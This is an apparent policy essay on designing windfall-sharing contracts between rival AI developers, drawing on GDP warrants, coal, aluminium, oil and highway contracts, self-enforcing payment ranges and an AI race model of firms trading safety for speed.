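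Some of the gains from AI go to suppliers and customers before the developer can report them as profit. Anthropic's operating costs rose to $17.5 billion in the quarter, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to computing power bought under short commitments. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) also attributes the loss to the cost of computing. Customers gained from price cuts and discounts, which lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. These costs and discounts reduce what a profit share collects, even if the developer is not trying to avoid paying.

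Payments for computing could become a form of evasion if the supplier and the developer have the same owners. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the companies Anthropic has committed to pay for computing, and both have also invested in Anthropic. An investor that is also a supplier can earn money from a developer that reports a loss. Tax authorities already require related companies to charge each other what strangers would pay, and an AI contract could use the same rule. The rule would be hard to apply to a new kind of chip that nobody else sells.

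**Market value** avoids many of these problems. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it a promising alternative, because managers can't easily push the share price down without angering shareholders. Investors also count future profits, so heavy spending on growth doesn't hide a company's success. But a company can be worth a trillion dollars and have no spare cash to make the payments. It could pay in shares instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest bonds that turn into shares once the firm earns a windfall. Birch would then share in Alder's rise in value without forcing Alder to sell anything. But Birch would also own part of its rival, which might draw scrutiny from competition authorities.

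### Output that AI caused

Two governments might prefer to share national output, or only the part that AI produced. Statistical agencies use international rules to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. They don't publish an official figure for the part due to AI, and it isn't clear what such a figure would mean.

Suppose a bank pays $10 million for an AI system to do the work of staff who cost $50 million. The developer gains $10 million in revenue and the bank saves $40 million. GDP hasn't changed yet, because the bank provides the same services as before and $50 million has moved from wages to profits. GDP grows only when the former staff produce something elsewhere. AI's contribution could therefore be measured as $10 million, $40 million, zero, or the value of what the former staff go on to produce. If the bank passes the saving on through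 lower prices, the measured contribution also depends on how well statisticians track those prices.

Estimates for the whole economy have the same problem. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Economists at Goldman Sachs later put the contribution of AI investment to growth over the whole year at close to zero. Much of the difference comes from imports. Taiwanese chips installed in an American data centre count as American investment, but GDP excludes goods made abroad, so the chips themselves add almost nothing to it. Furman's categories also included much equipment and software that had little to do with AI.

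Both calculations concern building AI, and its use is even harder to measure. GDP leaves out most of the benefit people get from free or cheap services. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024 beyond what they paid for it, based on a survey of how much money people would need to give it up for a month. No finance ministry would want to base payments to a foreign government on such a survey, though it may be a reasonable way to study welfare.

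Isolating AI's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Researchers can do this for a single task by giving an AI tool to some workers and not others. They can't do the same for a whole country, because firms that don't use AI still compete with firms that do. A national estimate would depend on an economic model, and each side could hire economists to defend a different one. This makes attribution the weakest part of any contract that relies on it. A share of total profit or GDP will include some gains unrelated to AI, but the parties can look up the total.

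### When the index misses the loss

Even if everyone accepts a contract's index, it may move differently from the loss the contract is meant to cover. This is called *basis risk*. A farmer with rainfall insurance has basis risk if the official rain gauge is twenty miles away, because it can rain there but not on the farm.

This problem is serious for AI profit. Suppose AI takes over work for which people used to earn $1 trillion a year, and running the systems costs $100 billion. If one company controls the technology, it might charge $900 billion and make a profit of $800 billion. If ten companies compete, the total price might fall to $150 billion, leaving them $50 billion in profit to divide. Workers lose $1 trillion in wages either way, but under the illustrative windfall function, the single company would owe $6.8 billion and the ten competitors would owe nothing.

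A country that relies on income from call centres or outsourced programming could therefore lose heavily while measured AI profit stays small. Free models that anyone can download would make this more likely. Customers of those services would be better off, but most of them live in other countries.

Let r be the correlation between the index and the loss, where 1 means they always move together and 0 means they are unrelated. The best contract that pays in proportion to the index still leaves a share

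√(1 − r²)

of the original uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.5, about 87% of the uncertainty remains. Even at 0.9, about 44% does. An index with only a loose connection to the loss is closer to a bet than to insurance.

It helps to tie payments to the harm itself, such as unemployment or a fall in wages. American law already does this for ordinary recessions, without requiring anyone to show what caused the job losses. A state extends unemployment benefits when the share of covered workers claiming them averages at least 5% over thirteen weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, similarly proposed temporary benefits that would start automatically when measures of AI disruption passed preset thresholds.

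A threshold based on harm removes the need to attribute job losses to AI, but payments could come due in a year when unemployment is high and AI companies earn very little to fund them. Anthropic's October 2025 survey of policy ideas grouped them by how severe the disruption might become, and reserved some of the larger measures, such as national investment funds and new taxes, for the faster scenarios. A fund that collects early and pays out when the harm threshold is met would address the timing problem, but someone would have to contribute before the large AI profits arrived.

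### What happened to payments linked to GDP

Governments have already promised payments based on national output. When Argentina restructured its debt in 2005, it gave its creditors *GDP warrants*, securities that paid extra if the economy did well. Each year's payment was 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded a reference path written into the contract, but Argentina owed it only if GDP also grew faster than the path that year. Each holder received a fixed fraction of the payment, and payments would stop once they totaled 48 cents per dollar of the warrants' face value.

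Argentina's economy grew quickly, and the warrants paid close to $10 billion by the end of 2012. Some of that was probably an overpayment, because the country's statistics agency had understated inflation for years, which made real growth look faster than it was. The government saved money on its inflation-linked bonds but lost some of those savings on the warrants.

For 2013, the reference growth rate was 3.22%. The agency's existing series, which valued output at 1993 prices, had pointed to growth of about 5%. In early 2014 the agency switched to 2004 prices and reported growth of 3%. Argentina announced that no payment was due.

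The change of base year may have been statistically sound, since 1993 prices were badly out of date. The contract allowed for such a change by multiplying the reference path by the ratio of the new GDP figure to the old one. The investors argued that each year needed its own ratio. The new prices would then cancel out, and growth at 1993 prices would still be compared with 3.22%. Argentina's reading left the 3% figure in place.

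In April 2023, the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay about €643 million to the four funds that had sued. The total due on all the euro warrants was about €1.33 billion. Argentina lost its appeal the following year. The payment had been due in December 2014, so a dispute about one adjustment clause took almost a decade to settle.

The growth condition greatly increased the amount in dispute. At 3.21% growth Argentina would owe nothing, and at 3.23% it would owe 5% of the whole gap between GDP and the path. A small revision would have barely changed a payment based only on that gap. Another problem was that Argentina's own agency produced the figure. The Windfall Clause is better protected against this because a signatory has no control over the World Bank's estimate of world output, although it does prepare its own accounts.

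Ukraine's warrants, from its 2015 restructuring, had a different fault, which was that a rebound from a collapse could trigger payments. They paid 15% of the value of growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of growth above 4%, but only if GDP exceeded about $125 billion. A cap limited the payments only until 2025. After Russia's full-scale invasion, GDP fell by about 29% in 2022 and then grew by about 5% in 2023. The economy was still a quarter smaller than before the invasion, but the warrants required a payment of more than half a billion dollars.

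Ukraine missed that payment in June 2025. In December the holders agreed to exchange warrants with a face value of about $2.6 billion for roughly $3.5 billion of new bonds with fixed terms. Ukraine had to promise definite payments to end its open-ended obligation to share the gains from its recovery.

An AI contract based on yearly growth could fail in the same way. If AI first disrupted an economy and then helped it recover, the country might owe money for the recovery while its people were still poorer than before. Measuring the level of output against an agreed path would avoid this. A cap on payments would also help, since neither side can know what 40% of all growth above 4% would cost if AI made the economy grow by 20% a year.

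### Would firms sign, and would they pay?

Many people first object that no firm with a real chance of a windfall would sign the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such a firm shouldn't expect to keep the whole windfall anyway. If one company earned trillions while many people lost their jobs, governments would probably tax it heavily or seize its assets, so a voluntary promise might cost little extra. Signing would also immediately improve the firm's reputation with its staff and the public. In a 2019 talk about the project, O'Keefe said informal conversations in a few places had gone fairly well.

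The reply about taxes has two weaknesses. A company can lobby over its tax rate, even though it can't choose it, and signing removes only one of the bills it might face. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that a fair and broadly legitimate global tax replace the payments, and that an independent body judge whether a tax qualifies. A national tax might not qualify, because the money would go mostly to citizens of a country that is already rich, so a signatory could end up owing both the tax and the payments.

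Investors might also prefer firms that have not signed. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting signatories issue new shares whose claim on profits ranks ahead of the clause. But if the new shareholders bear none of the cost, the old ones bear more, unless the distributors receive less. A firm could issue such shares until almost none of its profit was left for the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if signatories' disadvantage can't be removed. The disadvantage would be smaller if all the leading firms signed together.

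A company might instead move its headquarters to a friendlier country. This works better against a tax than against a contract, because the contract would still bind the company after the move and the clause would count profits earned anywhere. The distributor would need a court with power over the company's assets, so the parties should choose the courts and the governing law when they sign.

The hardest objection is that a firm might be too powerful to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributors an ownership stake, making the firm pay the distributors' legal costs, and giving them access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They don't claim that this would be enough. In the talk, O'Keefe also worried that a company's directors might keep the benefits for insiders, so that even the shareholders would have trouble collecting.

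In a 2020 critique, reproduced in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike imagined a firm that makes $11 trillion a year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion looking for a way out of the clause. If the people who wrote the clause had a budget of $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one. The ratio was below a thousand to one in the "McLibel" case, where McDonald's sued two campaigners who mostly represented themselves.

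Leike called the figures made up, and they are too high under the illustrative rates. A firm earning $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to escape the payment. The ratio would still be about 200,000 to one. A commenter replied that legal spending has declining returns because the supply of good lawyers and useful arguments is limited. That is probably right if the court is honest, but it is less reassuring if the money goes to changing the law or choosing the judges.

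A firm might save money by refusing to pay even if it doesn't win outright in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student, argues that breaking the promise would often be cheaper than keeping it. Suppose a firm owes $250 billion, and fighting in court would cost it $5 billion. If it has a 60% chance of being made to pay, refusing would cost it $155 billion on average. With these numbers, and leaving aside damage to the firm's reputation, refusing is cheaper unless the chance of having to pay is above 98%. A penalty in the contract could make paying cheaper, but an English court might refuse to enforce a penalty large enough to do that.

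The problem is worst before the windfall arrives. If a firm sells its most promising technology early, the distributor has to persuade a judge that the technology would have earned more than 1% of world output. The judge may find this too speculative and award very little. Once the profit appears in audited accounts, the distributor can sue for a definite sum, which is much simpler.

The analysis suggests that an expert panel should put a value on any early breach, though the firm would push for sceptics on the panel. It also recommends that the firm promise to issue a special class of shares. English courts usually award damages for an unpaid sum, but they are more willing to order a company to hand over something the other side can't buy elsewhere. If the firm issued the shares at signing, the distributor would already hold its claim when the windfall came and would need less from a court.

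## When an indexed payment removes the wish to renegotiate

A company that would save money by breaking a contract will keep looking for a way out, however carefully the lawyers wrote it. Alder and Birch can make a breach more expensive. They can also try to choose payments that neither would gain by challenging. Tying payments to an index such as profit may help, because the amount due then changes with the outcome. But that amount has to change in step with what each company could get by challenging the payment.

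### The self-enforcing range

The *self-enforcing range* is the range of payments at which neither side gains by refusing to pay or by reopening the deal. Suppose Alder has won the race and owes Birch t(s) in outcome s. Let c(s) be what a breach would cost Alder, including legal fees, damages, lost customers and any help it still needs from Birch. Let d(s) be what Birch could expect to end up with if it reopened the deal, after subtracting the cost of the fight. Both companies leave the contract alone when

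d(s) ≤ t(s) ≤ c(s).

The condition means only that neither Alder nor Birch expects to gain by trying to renegotiate. Alder would still like to pay less, and Birch would still like to receive more.

Hart's *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* takes the idea from earlier work, including a 1996 paper by Benjamin Klein, and explains where the range comes from. A buyer and a seller agree on a price before they know what the good will be worth to the buyer or cost the seller. To get the full value, each has to help the other in ways that no contract can describe, such as answering questions quickly. Either can attempt a *hold-up*, a threat to stop cooperating unless the other accepts a new price. The victim takes offence, and although the two still trade, from then on they do only what a contract can describe, which destroys part of the gains from trade.

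Suppose the good costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer, neither has an alternative, and a quarrel destroys 20% of the gains. A quarrel would then reduce the gains from 60 to 48, which the two would split evenly. The seller will start a quarrel if the contract price is below 40 + 24 = 64, and the buyer will start one if it is above 100 − 24 = 76. Between 64 and 76 neither will, and the width of that range, 12, equals the gains a quarrel would destroy. If a quarrel destroyed nothing, the range would shrink to a single price, 70.

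If the good turns out to be worth 160 to the buyer, the range moves to 88–112. No fixed price fits both cases, and a seller paid only 70 would demand more. The parties could instead agree on a price of 70 when a published index is low and 100 when it is high. If the index reliably follows the buyer's value, neither side has a reason to quarrel. Hart proves that an indexed price beats a fixed one whenever the best price varies with the index.

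In the model, the range has width only because both sides would lose something valuable in a quarrel. Once Alder has won, it may not need anything from Birch, so courts would have to impose most of the penalty for a breach. Hart assumes that no outsider can tell who caused the breakdown, and notes that if a court could, the parties could set damages high enough to prevent hold-ups altogether. Courts can judge a debt calculated from audited profit much more easily than a promise to be helpful. Alder and Birch's contract should therefore be sturdier than the ones Hart has in mind, as long as a court can make the winner pay.

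### A share that holds in every outcome

Suppose the winner's gains from AI turn out to be 100, 400 or 1,000. In each case, Birch could get 10% of the gains by reopening the deal, and a breach would cost Alder 30% of them. The table compares a fixed payment of 50 with a 20% share of the gains.

| Gains | Self-enforcing range | Fixed payment of 50 | 20% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 to 30 | Alder refuses to pay | 20, both accept |
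| 400 | 40 to 120 | Both accept | 80, both accept |
| 1,000 | 100 to 300 | Birch reopens the deal | 200, both accept |

The fixed payment survives only in the middle outcome. Both companies would accept a fixed payment of 110 when the gains are 400 or 1,000, but Alder would refuse to pay it when they are 100. No fixed payment can survive all three outcomes, because it would have to be at least 100 and at most 30. Any share between 10% and 30% survives all of them.

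### When winning makes it cheaper to refuse

The 20% share works because both companies' bargaining positions in the example grow in proportion to the gains. But a company that gains 1,000 from AI may also have a decisive lead, with customers who have no alternative, governments that depend on its systems, and more money to spend in court than anyone else. Suppose that lead cuts its cost of breach in the largest outcome from 300 to 50. It still owes 200, so it saves 150 by refusing to pay, and the contract fails in the outcome that Birch most wanted it to cover.

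The cost of breach could fall this far without any collapse of the legal system. Let q be the chance that a court makes Alder pay in full, and let L be what Alder loses in legal fees and business by fighting, whatever the result. Refusing to pay t costs Alder q · t + L on average, so it prefers to pay only if

t ≤ L / (1 − q).

If L is 20 and q is about 93%, Alder will honour a debt of up to 300. If q falls to 60%, the limit is 50, far below the 200 Alder owes.

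Birch would probably still get something. Alder might offer 50 to end the dispute, and Birch would do well to accept. The contract would then pay 20, 80 and 50 in the three outcomes instead of 20, 80 and 200. If the outcomes are equally likely, Birch's average falls from 100 to 50. Birch should expect this when it signs, and shouldn't give up much in return for the promised 200.

With a percentage payment, whether Alder has reason to breach depends on the cost of breach as a share of the gains. If that cost stays at 50 however much Alder earns, a 20% share fails once the gains pass 250, because the payment then exceeds the cost of breach. A 10% share fails once the gains pass 500, and a 5% share once they pass 1,000. Indexing therefore helps when the index follows both sides' bargaining positions, but fails when the amount due rises as the power to compel payment falls.

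### Coal contracts

Electric utilities and coal mines have long used indexed contracts. Joskow's *Price control in long term contracts* (1987) found that the vast majority of the contracts it sampled used either a base price with an escalation formula or a cost-plus formula. Under an escalation formula, a ton of coal might start at $30, with 40% of the price tied to a wage index, 30% tied to a materials index and 30% fixed. If wages rise by 10% and materials by 20%, the price rises to $33. A cost-plus contract pays the mine's actual costs plus a margin, so the price follows costs more closely, but the mine has little reason to keep them down.

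On average, contract prices adjusted to major changes in the cost of supplying coal. But Joskow also found some rigidities that seemed to reflect conditions when the parties signed, and some contract prices tracked market values very poorly. If the market price doubled to $60 while the formula gave $33, the mine's owner would cover its costs but still want to sell to someone else.

The coal contracts give indexing moderate support. Experienced companies with a lot at stake repeatedly chose it, and Hart reports that Joskow and other researchers think they did so more to prevent opportunism than to avoid risk. But nearly all the contracts had some kind of adjustment, so we can't tell from them how many more disputes fixed prices would have caused. The parties also didn't rely on formulas alone. According to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, coal contracts typically include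 clauses for reopening the terms at regular intervals, and their average length fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 years in the 1990s.

### An index that drifted

In 1967 the aluminium producer ALCOA agreed to smelt raw material for Essex, a wire maker, until at least the end of 1983. The initial price was 15 cents a pound, made up of a fixed part and three indexed parts. The indexed part for costs other than labour started at 3 cents and followed a national index of wholesale prices. The economist Alan Greenspan helped ALCOA with the formula, and both companies checked the index's past record before signing. ALCOA aimed to earn about 4 cents a pound and could foresee earning anywhere from 1 to 7.

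In *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc* (1980), the United States District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania described how, from 1973, higher oil prices and the cost of pollution controls pushed up the price of electricity, the largest non-labour cost in smelting. Between 1967 and 1978, the wholesale index roughly doubled, while ALCOA's non-labour costs rose almost sixfold. By then the indexed part of the price was about 6.3 cents a pound, against actual costs of 22.7 cents. ALCOA lost $8.6 million on the contract in 1978 and stood to lose more than $75 million over the rest of the term.

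ALCOA acted as the theory predicts when its payment fell below its range. In 1975 its chief executive proposed to the president of Essex that they replace the index with actual costs. The two men later disagreed about whether Essex had accepted. The companies agreed on a temporary surcharge, but it covered only part of ALCOA's loss. In June 1979 ALCOA told Essex that it was cutting deliveries by 15%, and Essex argued that the contract gave ALCOA no right to cut them.

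The District Court rewrote the price so that ALCOA would receive the higher of the contract price and a price that gave it a profit of one cent a pound, up to the contract's existing ceiling of 65% of the market price of aluminium. Other American courts have rarely been so generous. The Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on Johnson & Johnson's surgical robot is more typical.

An accurate cost index would have ended ALCOA's losses, but ALCOA would still have had a strong reason to want out of the contract, because the market price of aluminium had risen even faster than its costs. In June 1979 Essex was reselling some of the metal for about 73 cents a pound, having paid about 36 cents for it in total, so ALCOA could have earned far more from another buyer. The case is evidence against indexes that track only one side's costs. It also shows that an index's good record proves little once the economy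 changes, and any index that AI companies choose will have to work through a much larger change than an oil shock.

### Oil contracts and expropriation

In oil contracts, the payer is a company that can't move its wells, and the payee is the government of the country where they are. In *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, Stroebel and van Benthem (2013) used software to calculate what governments would collect at different oil prices under 2,468 agreements in 38 countries. The agreements combined many taxes, but the total rose almost in a straight line with the oil price. The payments were therefore indexed to the oil price in practice, even though few of the taxes mentioned it.

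Governments broke or rewrote many such agreements anyway. When oil prices rose sharply between 2003 and 2008, Algeria, Bolivia, China, Ecuador, Russia and Venezuela seized assets or imposed surprise taxes. Russia made Shell cut its share of the Sakhalin field from 55% to 27.5%, for a price observers considered far below market value.

A fixed percentage split of profits can fail when prices rise. Suppose oil costs $30 a barrel to extract, the government and the company split the profit evenly, and seizing the field would cost the government the equivalent of $20 a barrel in lawsuits, lost investment and lower output. When oil sells for $50, the company keeps $10 a barrel, less than a seizure would cost the government. At $100 the company keeps $35, so the government would gain $15 a barrel by taking over. The even split stops being self-enforcing once the price passes $70. To remove the incentive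 to seize the field, the contract would have to give the government all the additional profit above that price.

Stroebel and van Benthem reach the same conclusion more generally. In their model, straight-line contracts can cause extra expropriations at high prices, and the timing of actual expropriations fits the model. Even the best contract in the model may not prevent every expropriation, because a company that doesn't know how much expropriation would hurt the government may accept some risk of it in order to offer the government more protection against low prices.

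This protection matters because the government usually depends on oil revenue much more than the company does. When the oil price collapsed, Gabon had to cut its 2009 budget by 13%. If governments could bind themselves to a contract, a company that didn't mind risk would pay them a steady amount whatever the price. But a steady payment would tempt the government most to expropriate when prices were high. Countries that lose little by expropriating therefore get contracts that pay them more in good years and less in bad ones. Alder and Birch face a similar trade-off, because the winner may not be willing to make the payments that would best insure the loser.

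Engel and Fischer's *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* proposes capping the present value of what the company can collect, with firms competing for the contract by bidding the lowest cap. This avoids the very high profits that invite seizure. Without a cap in the contract, a government may impose one afterwards. Engel and Fischer quote President Salvador Allende, who told the United Nations that when Chile nationalised its copper mines, it deducted from the compensation any profits since 1956 above 12% a year.

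The oil evidence supports indexing but suggests that a flat percentage may be too low when revenues are high. A steeper schedule works in oil because the party that can most easily break the deal is the one receiving the money, so higher payments give it more reason to keep the deal. It would be a mistake to apply this directly to Alder and Birch, because the party with the growing power to break their contract is the one that pays, and a steeper schedule only gives it more to save by refusing. The oil lesson fits better when an AI company owes money to a government that could tax or nationalise it.

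### Water, power and transport concessions

A concession gives a private firm the right to run a service such as a water system for a fixed period, usually 20 to 30 years, in return for what users pay. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004), the standard World Bank study of how these deals hold up, found that governments and firms in Latin America and the Caribbean renegotiated about 68% of them. The share was 41% in electricity, 78% in transport and 92% in water. In one large sample of water and transport projects, the first changes came on average only three and a half years after signing. Renegotiation is also common in later projects elsewhere. GI Hub's *Summary data analysis* found it in 33% of the projects it studied and in 42% of transport projects, and suggests that the true figures are higher because many projects still had years to run.

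*Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, which covers 307 projects in five countries between 1989 and 2000, identifies price-cap contracts as especially prone to renegotiation. Under a price cap, a regulator sets the most a firm may charge for several years, so the firm bears most of the risk that its costs will rise. Price caps are usually indexed to general inflation rather than to the firm's own costs, which was also ALCOA's problem. The study also found that whether a country has a regulator in place when it awards a concession affects the likelihood of renegotiation.

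An index can also fail because the payer can no longer afford the payment. In the 1990s, Argentina's gas-transport companies charged prices that were set in dollars and rose with American producer prices. When the peso collapsed in January 2002, these terms would have raised prices in pesos enormously just as many Argentines were losing their jobs. The government converted the prices at one peso to the dollar and abolished the indexing.

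The concessions are weak evidence about indexing in particular. Some firms may have bid too low because they expected to renegotiate, and some renegotiations made both sides better off. But the concessions show that a long contract with detailed terms can be renegotiated within a few years, even without a disruption as large as advanced AI.

### Highways that end at a revenue total

Traffic on a new highway is hard to predict, and a private operator can do little to change it. Most governments have nevertheless given operators a fixed number of years to collect tolls. In *Least-Present-Value-of-Revenue Auctions and Highway Franchising*, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2001) propose letting the length of the franchise vary instead. The government sets the toll, and firms bid the total revenue they would accept in present value, which discounts later revenue. The lowest bid wins, and the franchise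 ends when the operator has collected that amount.

Suppose a highway costs 100 to build, the interest rate is 5%, and tolls will bring in either 6 or 12 a year. Under a 20-year franchise, the operator collects a present value of about 76 if traffic is light and 152 if it is heavy. The operator will ask for help if traffic is light, and the public will ask why it is still paying if traffic is heavy. If the franchise instead ends once the operator has collected a present value of 100, it lasts about 36 years with light traffic and 11 with heavy traffic, and the operator recovers its costs either way. *Highway franchising*, which works through a similar two-outcome case, notes that users also face no risk, because they pay the same present value in both outcomes.

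Fixed-term concessions have a poor record. France awarded four highway concessions in the early 1970s, and three of them went bankrupt after the oil shock and needed a government bailout (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic 2002, *A New Approach to Private Roads*). Writing about Latin America, Engel and colleagues argue that competitive auctions for fixed terms almost guarantee losses when traffic is low, because firms bid away any cushion, and that these losses lead to renegotiation. *Revenue Based Auctions and Unbundling Infrastructure Franchises* also links fixed terms to pressure for government guarantees.

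In the 1998 working-paper version of their proposal, Engel and colleagues calculated that under conditions typical of developing countries, the variable term could be worth as much as a third of the highway's cost. The figure comes from a model, so it doesn't show how often real franchises of this type avoid renegotiation. The method has limits even in theory. If tolls bring in only 4 a year, their present value never reaches 100, so the franchise would last forever and the operator would still fall short. An operator also gains little from attracting drivers, because more traffic ends its franchise sooner.

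Highways offer good support for indexing in one respect, because the variable term adjusts to the main thing nobody could predict and toll revenue is easy to count. A variable term works less well for sharing a windfall. Suppose Alder pays Birch 10% of its profit until Birch has received $20 billion in present value, again at 5% interest. If Alder earns $20 billion a year, this takes about 14 years. If it earns $200 billion a year, it takes about one. Alder has little reason to break a promise that ends so quickly, but Birch gets the same amount whether Alder's success is moderate or huge.

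### Capping the payment and changing its slope

In the outcome where Alder gains 1,000, a breach would cost it only 50. Birch's position has weakened too. If Birch could get 30 by reopening the deal, the self-enforcing range becomes 30 to 50. Capping the 20% share at 50 would produce payments of 20, 50 and 50 in the three outcomes, each within its self-enforcing range.

The cap makes the contract hold mainly by fixing in advance what Alder would have conceded anyway, which saves the cost of a dispute. Birch receives no more in the largest outcome than it would have after a breach, and in the middle outcome it receives 30 less than under the uncapped share. The companies also have to guess the cost of breach years ahead. If it turns out to be 40, Alder would rather breach than pay even the capped 50.

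A **floor** protects Birch when the index understates how well Alder is doing, as the one-cent profit protected ALCOA. In the example, the floor can't be higher than 30, because Alder would refuse to pay more than that when its gains are 100. A floor is most likely to apply when the payer is short of money, which is also when they are most likely to default.

A **slope** that flattens leaves Birch some share of a very large success. If Alder owes 20% of the first 200 and 1% of everything above it, the payments on 100, 400 and 1,000 are 20, 42 and 48. All three fit, though the last two barely differ. The Windfall Clause's illustrative rates rise with profit instead, so the firm that could most easily refuse to pay would owe the most. The dispute over Argentina's GDP warrants showed that even a rising slope is safer than a step.

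### Ending or reopening the contract

An **expiry date** limits how far the economy can move from what the parties expected while the contract lasts. Hart's model can account for Victor Goldberg and John Erickson's observation that companies write shorter contracts when their markets are more volatile, and the shrinking coal contracts may be another example. For AI, a short contract could easily end before the gains arrive. If Alder and Birch signed for three years and the large profits came in the fifth, they would have to negotiate again when one of them was already ahead. Alder could also hold back products until the contract ended. Ending the contract only once a set total has been paid prevents this, as long as unpaid amounts earn interest.

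A **review clause** lets the parties renegotiate if an index goes above or below a stated level. Hart sees the advantage as partly emotional, because asking for talks that the contract provides for isn't a hostile act and needn't damage the relationship. This benefits even large companies. Hart cites the bad feeling after the 2007 mortgage crisis led the parties to renegotiate the buyout of a Home Depot business.

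But a review clause brings the talks forward to when the leader is strongest. If profits of 1,000 triggered a review, Alder could bargain the payment down from 200 to about 50 without breaching the contract. The clause would be safer if it allowed the parties to replace a broken index but not to change Birch's share, and if the old terms stayed in force until they agreed. Such a clause could have helped ALCOA in 1975. But the choice of a new index can move as much money as a change in Birch's share, so someone independent would have to choose the index.

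The parties could also write a range of permitted payments instead of a single formula, and settle on a figure later. Hart finds that a wider range makes hold-ups less likely, but each side then tends to feel entitled to the end of the range that favors it. A side that gets less than it hoped for may cooperate less, even though nobody has broken the contract.

### Handing something over before the outcome

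**Escrow** widens the range, whereas caps, slopes and reviews mostly keep the payment inside it. Alder deposits money with an outsider at signing and forfeits the money if it refuses to pay. A deposit of 150 would raise its cost of breach in the largest outcome from 50 to 200, just enough to protect the full 20% share. But Alder has to deposit the money before it knows which outcome it will face, and in the smallest one it gains only 100. Birch would have to make the same deposit, since it might win instead. Two companies that are borrowing heavily to build data centres are unlikely to leave that much money idle. They could deposit less and protect a smaller share, which may be the most practical use of escrow.

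Equity doesn't require the winner to have the cash in advance. If Alder and Birch exchange 10% of their shares when they sign, the winner has no single large payment to refuse. A *warrant*, like the one the OpenAI Foundation holds, can give its holder more shares if the company's value rises far enough, but the company still has to issue them.

Hart's model gives another reason to transfer property early. In the earlier example, the good costs 40 and is worth either 100 or 160 to the buyer. If the buyer also owns the key equipment and could use it elsewhere to earn 45% of what the good is worth to it, the self-enforcing price ranges become 41.5 to 53.5 and 52 to 76, so a fixed price of 53 now works in both cases. The equipment gives the buyer a better alternative when the good is worth more, which is when the seller could otherwise demand the most. For Birch, the equivalent might be a permanent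 licence to Alder's models or a guaranteed supply of computing power that Alder doesn't control. Alder would understandably be reluctant, since either would strengthen a competitor during the race.

Ownership isn't complete protection either. Alder's managers could issue many new shares to other people, move the most valuable technology into a company that Birch doesn't own, or never pay a dividend. Birch can ask for rights against each of these, but it would again need a court to enforce them. Shell already owned its 55% of the Sakhalin field when the Russian government decided to halve that stake.

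## A race model in which firms pledge early and learn their position later

Besides dividing the gains from AI, the contract may change how Alder and Birch race, because a company that loses less by coming second has less reason to cut corners on safety. Both can then gain from the contract even if neither is risk-averse. Bova and colleagues built their model of the Windfall Clause around this effect. In the model, firms pledge part of the prize before anyone knows who is ahead, then learn their positions, and then decide how careful to be.

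### The race without a pledge

The underlying race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each firm has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability equal to its own s. A disaster is worth 0 to every firm, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a firm doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

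Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and Alder leads Birch by Δ. If Alder chooses safety s, Birch can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If Birch lets Alder win, it gets (1 − e)s. Birch therefore undercuts Alder whenever s is above Δ/e. Alder chooses the highest safety that Birch won't undercut, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Alder's lead is at least e.

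Bova and colleagues' baseline has two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5. The winner's safety averages about 0.77 over all possible draws, which leaves a 23% chance of disaster. Each firm wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.77 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5), or about 0.58.

All of that danger comes from the firms knowing their capabilities. With the same numbers, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if no firm knows any capability, including its own, and about 19% if each knows only its own. A contract that depends on testing could therefore make the race more dangerous if the results are published. This may not hold in general, though. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, partly because states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart.

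### What the pledge changes

Now let the winner give a share τ of the prize to agreed causes. *Donation enmity*, written d here, is how bad a firm considers this use of the money on the same scale, so a prize that goes entirely to the causes is worth 1 − d to every firm. If the winner avoids disaster, the payoffs are

winner: 1 − τd

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d).

What drives the race is the gap between winning and losing, as a fraction of what winning is worth. Without a pledge that fraction is e. With one it is

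e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Suppose d is 0.4 and the pledge is half the prize. Winning is then worth 0.8 and losing 0.55, so the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. If the pledge is the whole prize, winning and losing are both worth 0.6, so neither firm gains by hurrying and the winner is fully safe.

Before they know their positions, firms accept a full pledge if their expected payoff with it, 1 − d, is at least the 0.58 they expect without one, so d can be as high as about 0.42. At d = 0.4, a full pledge raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.578 to 0.6. A half pledge lowers it slightly, to 0.575, because the firms give up a lot of money and the race is still fairly dangerous, so a compromise could be worse for them than either a full pledge or none.

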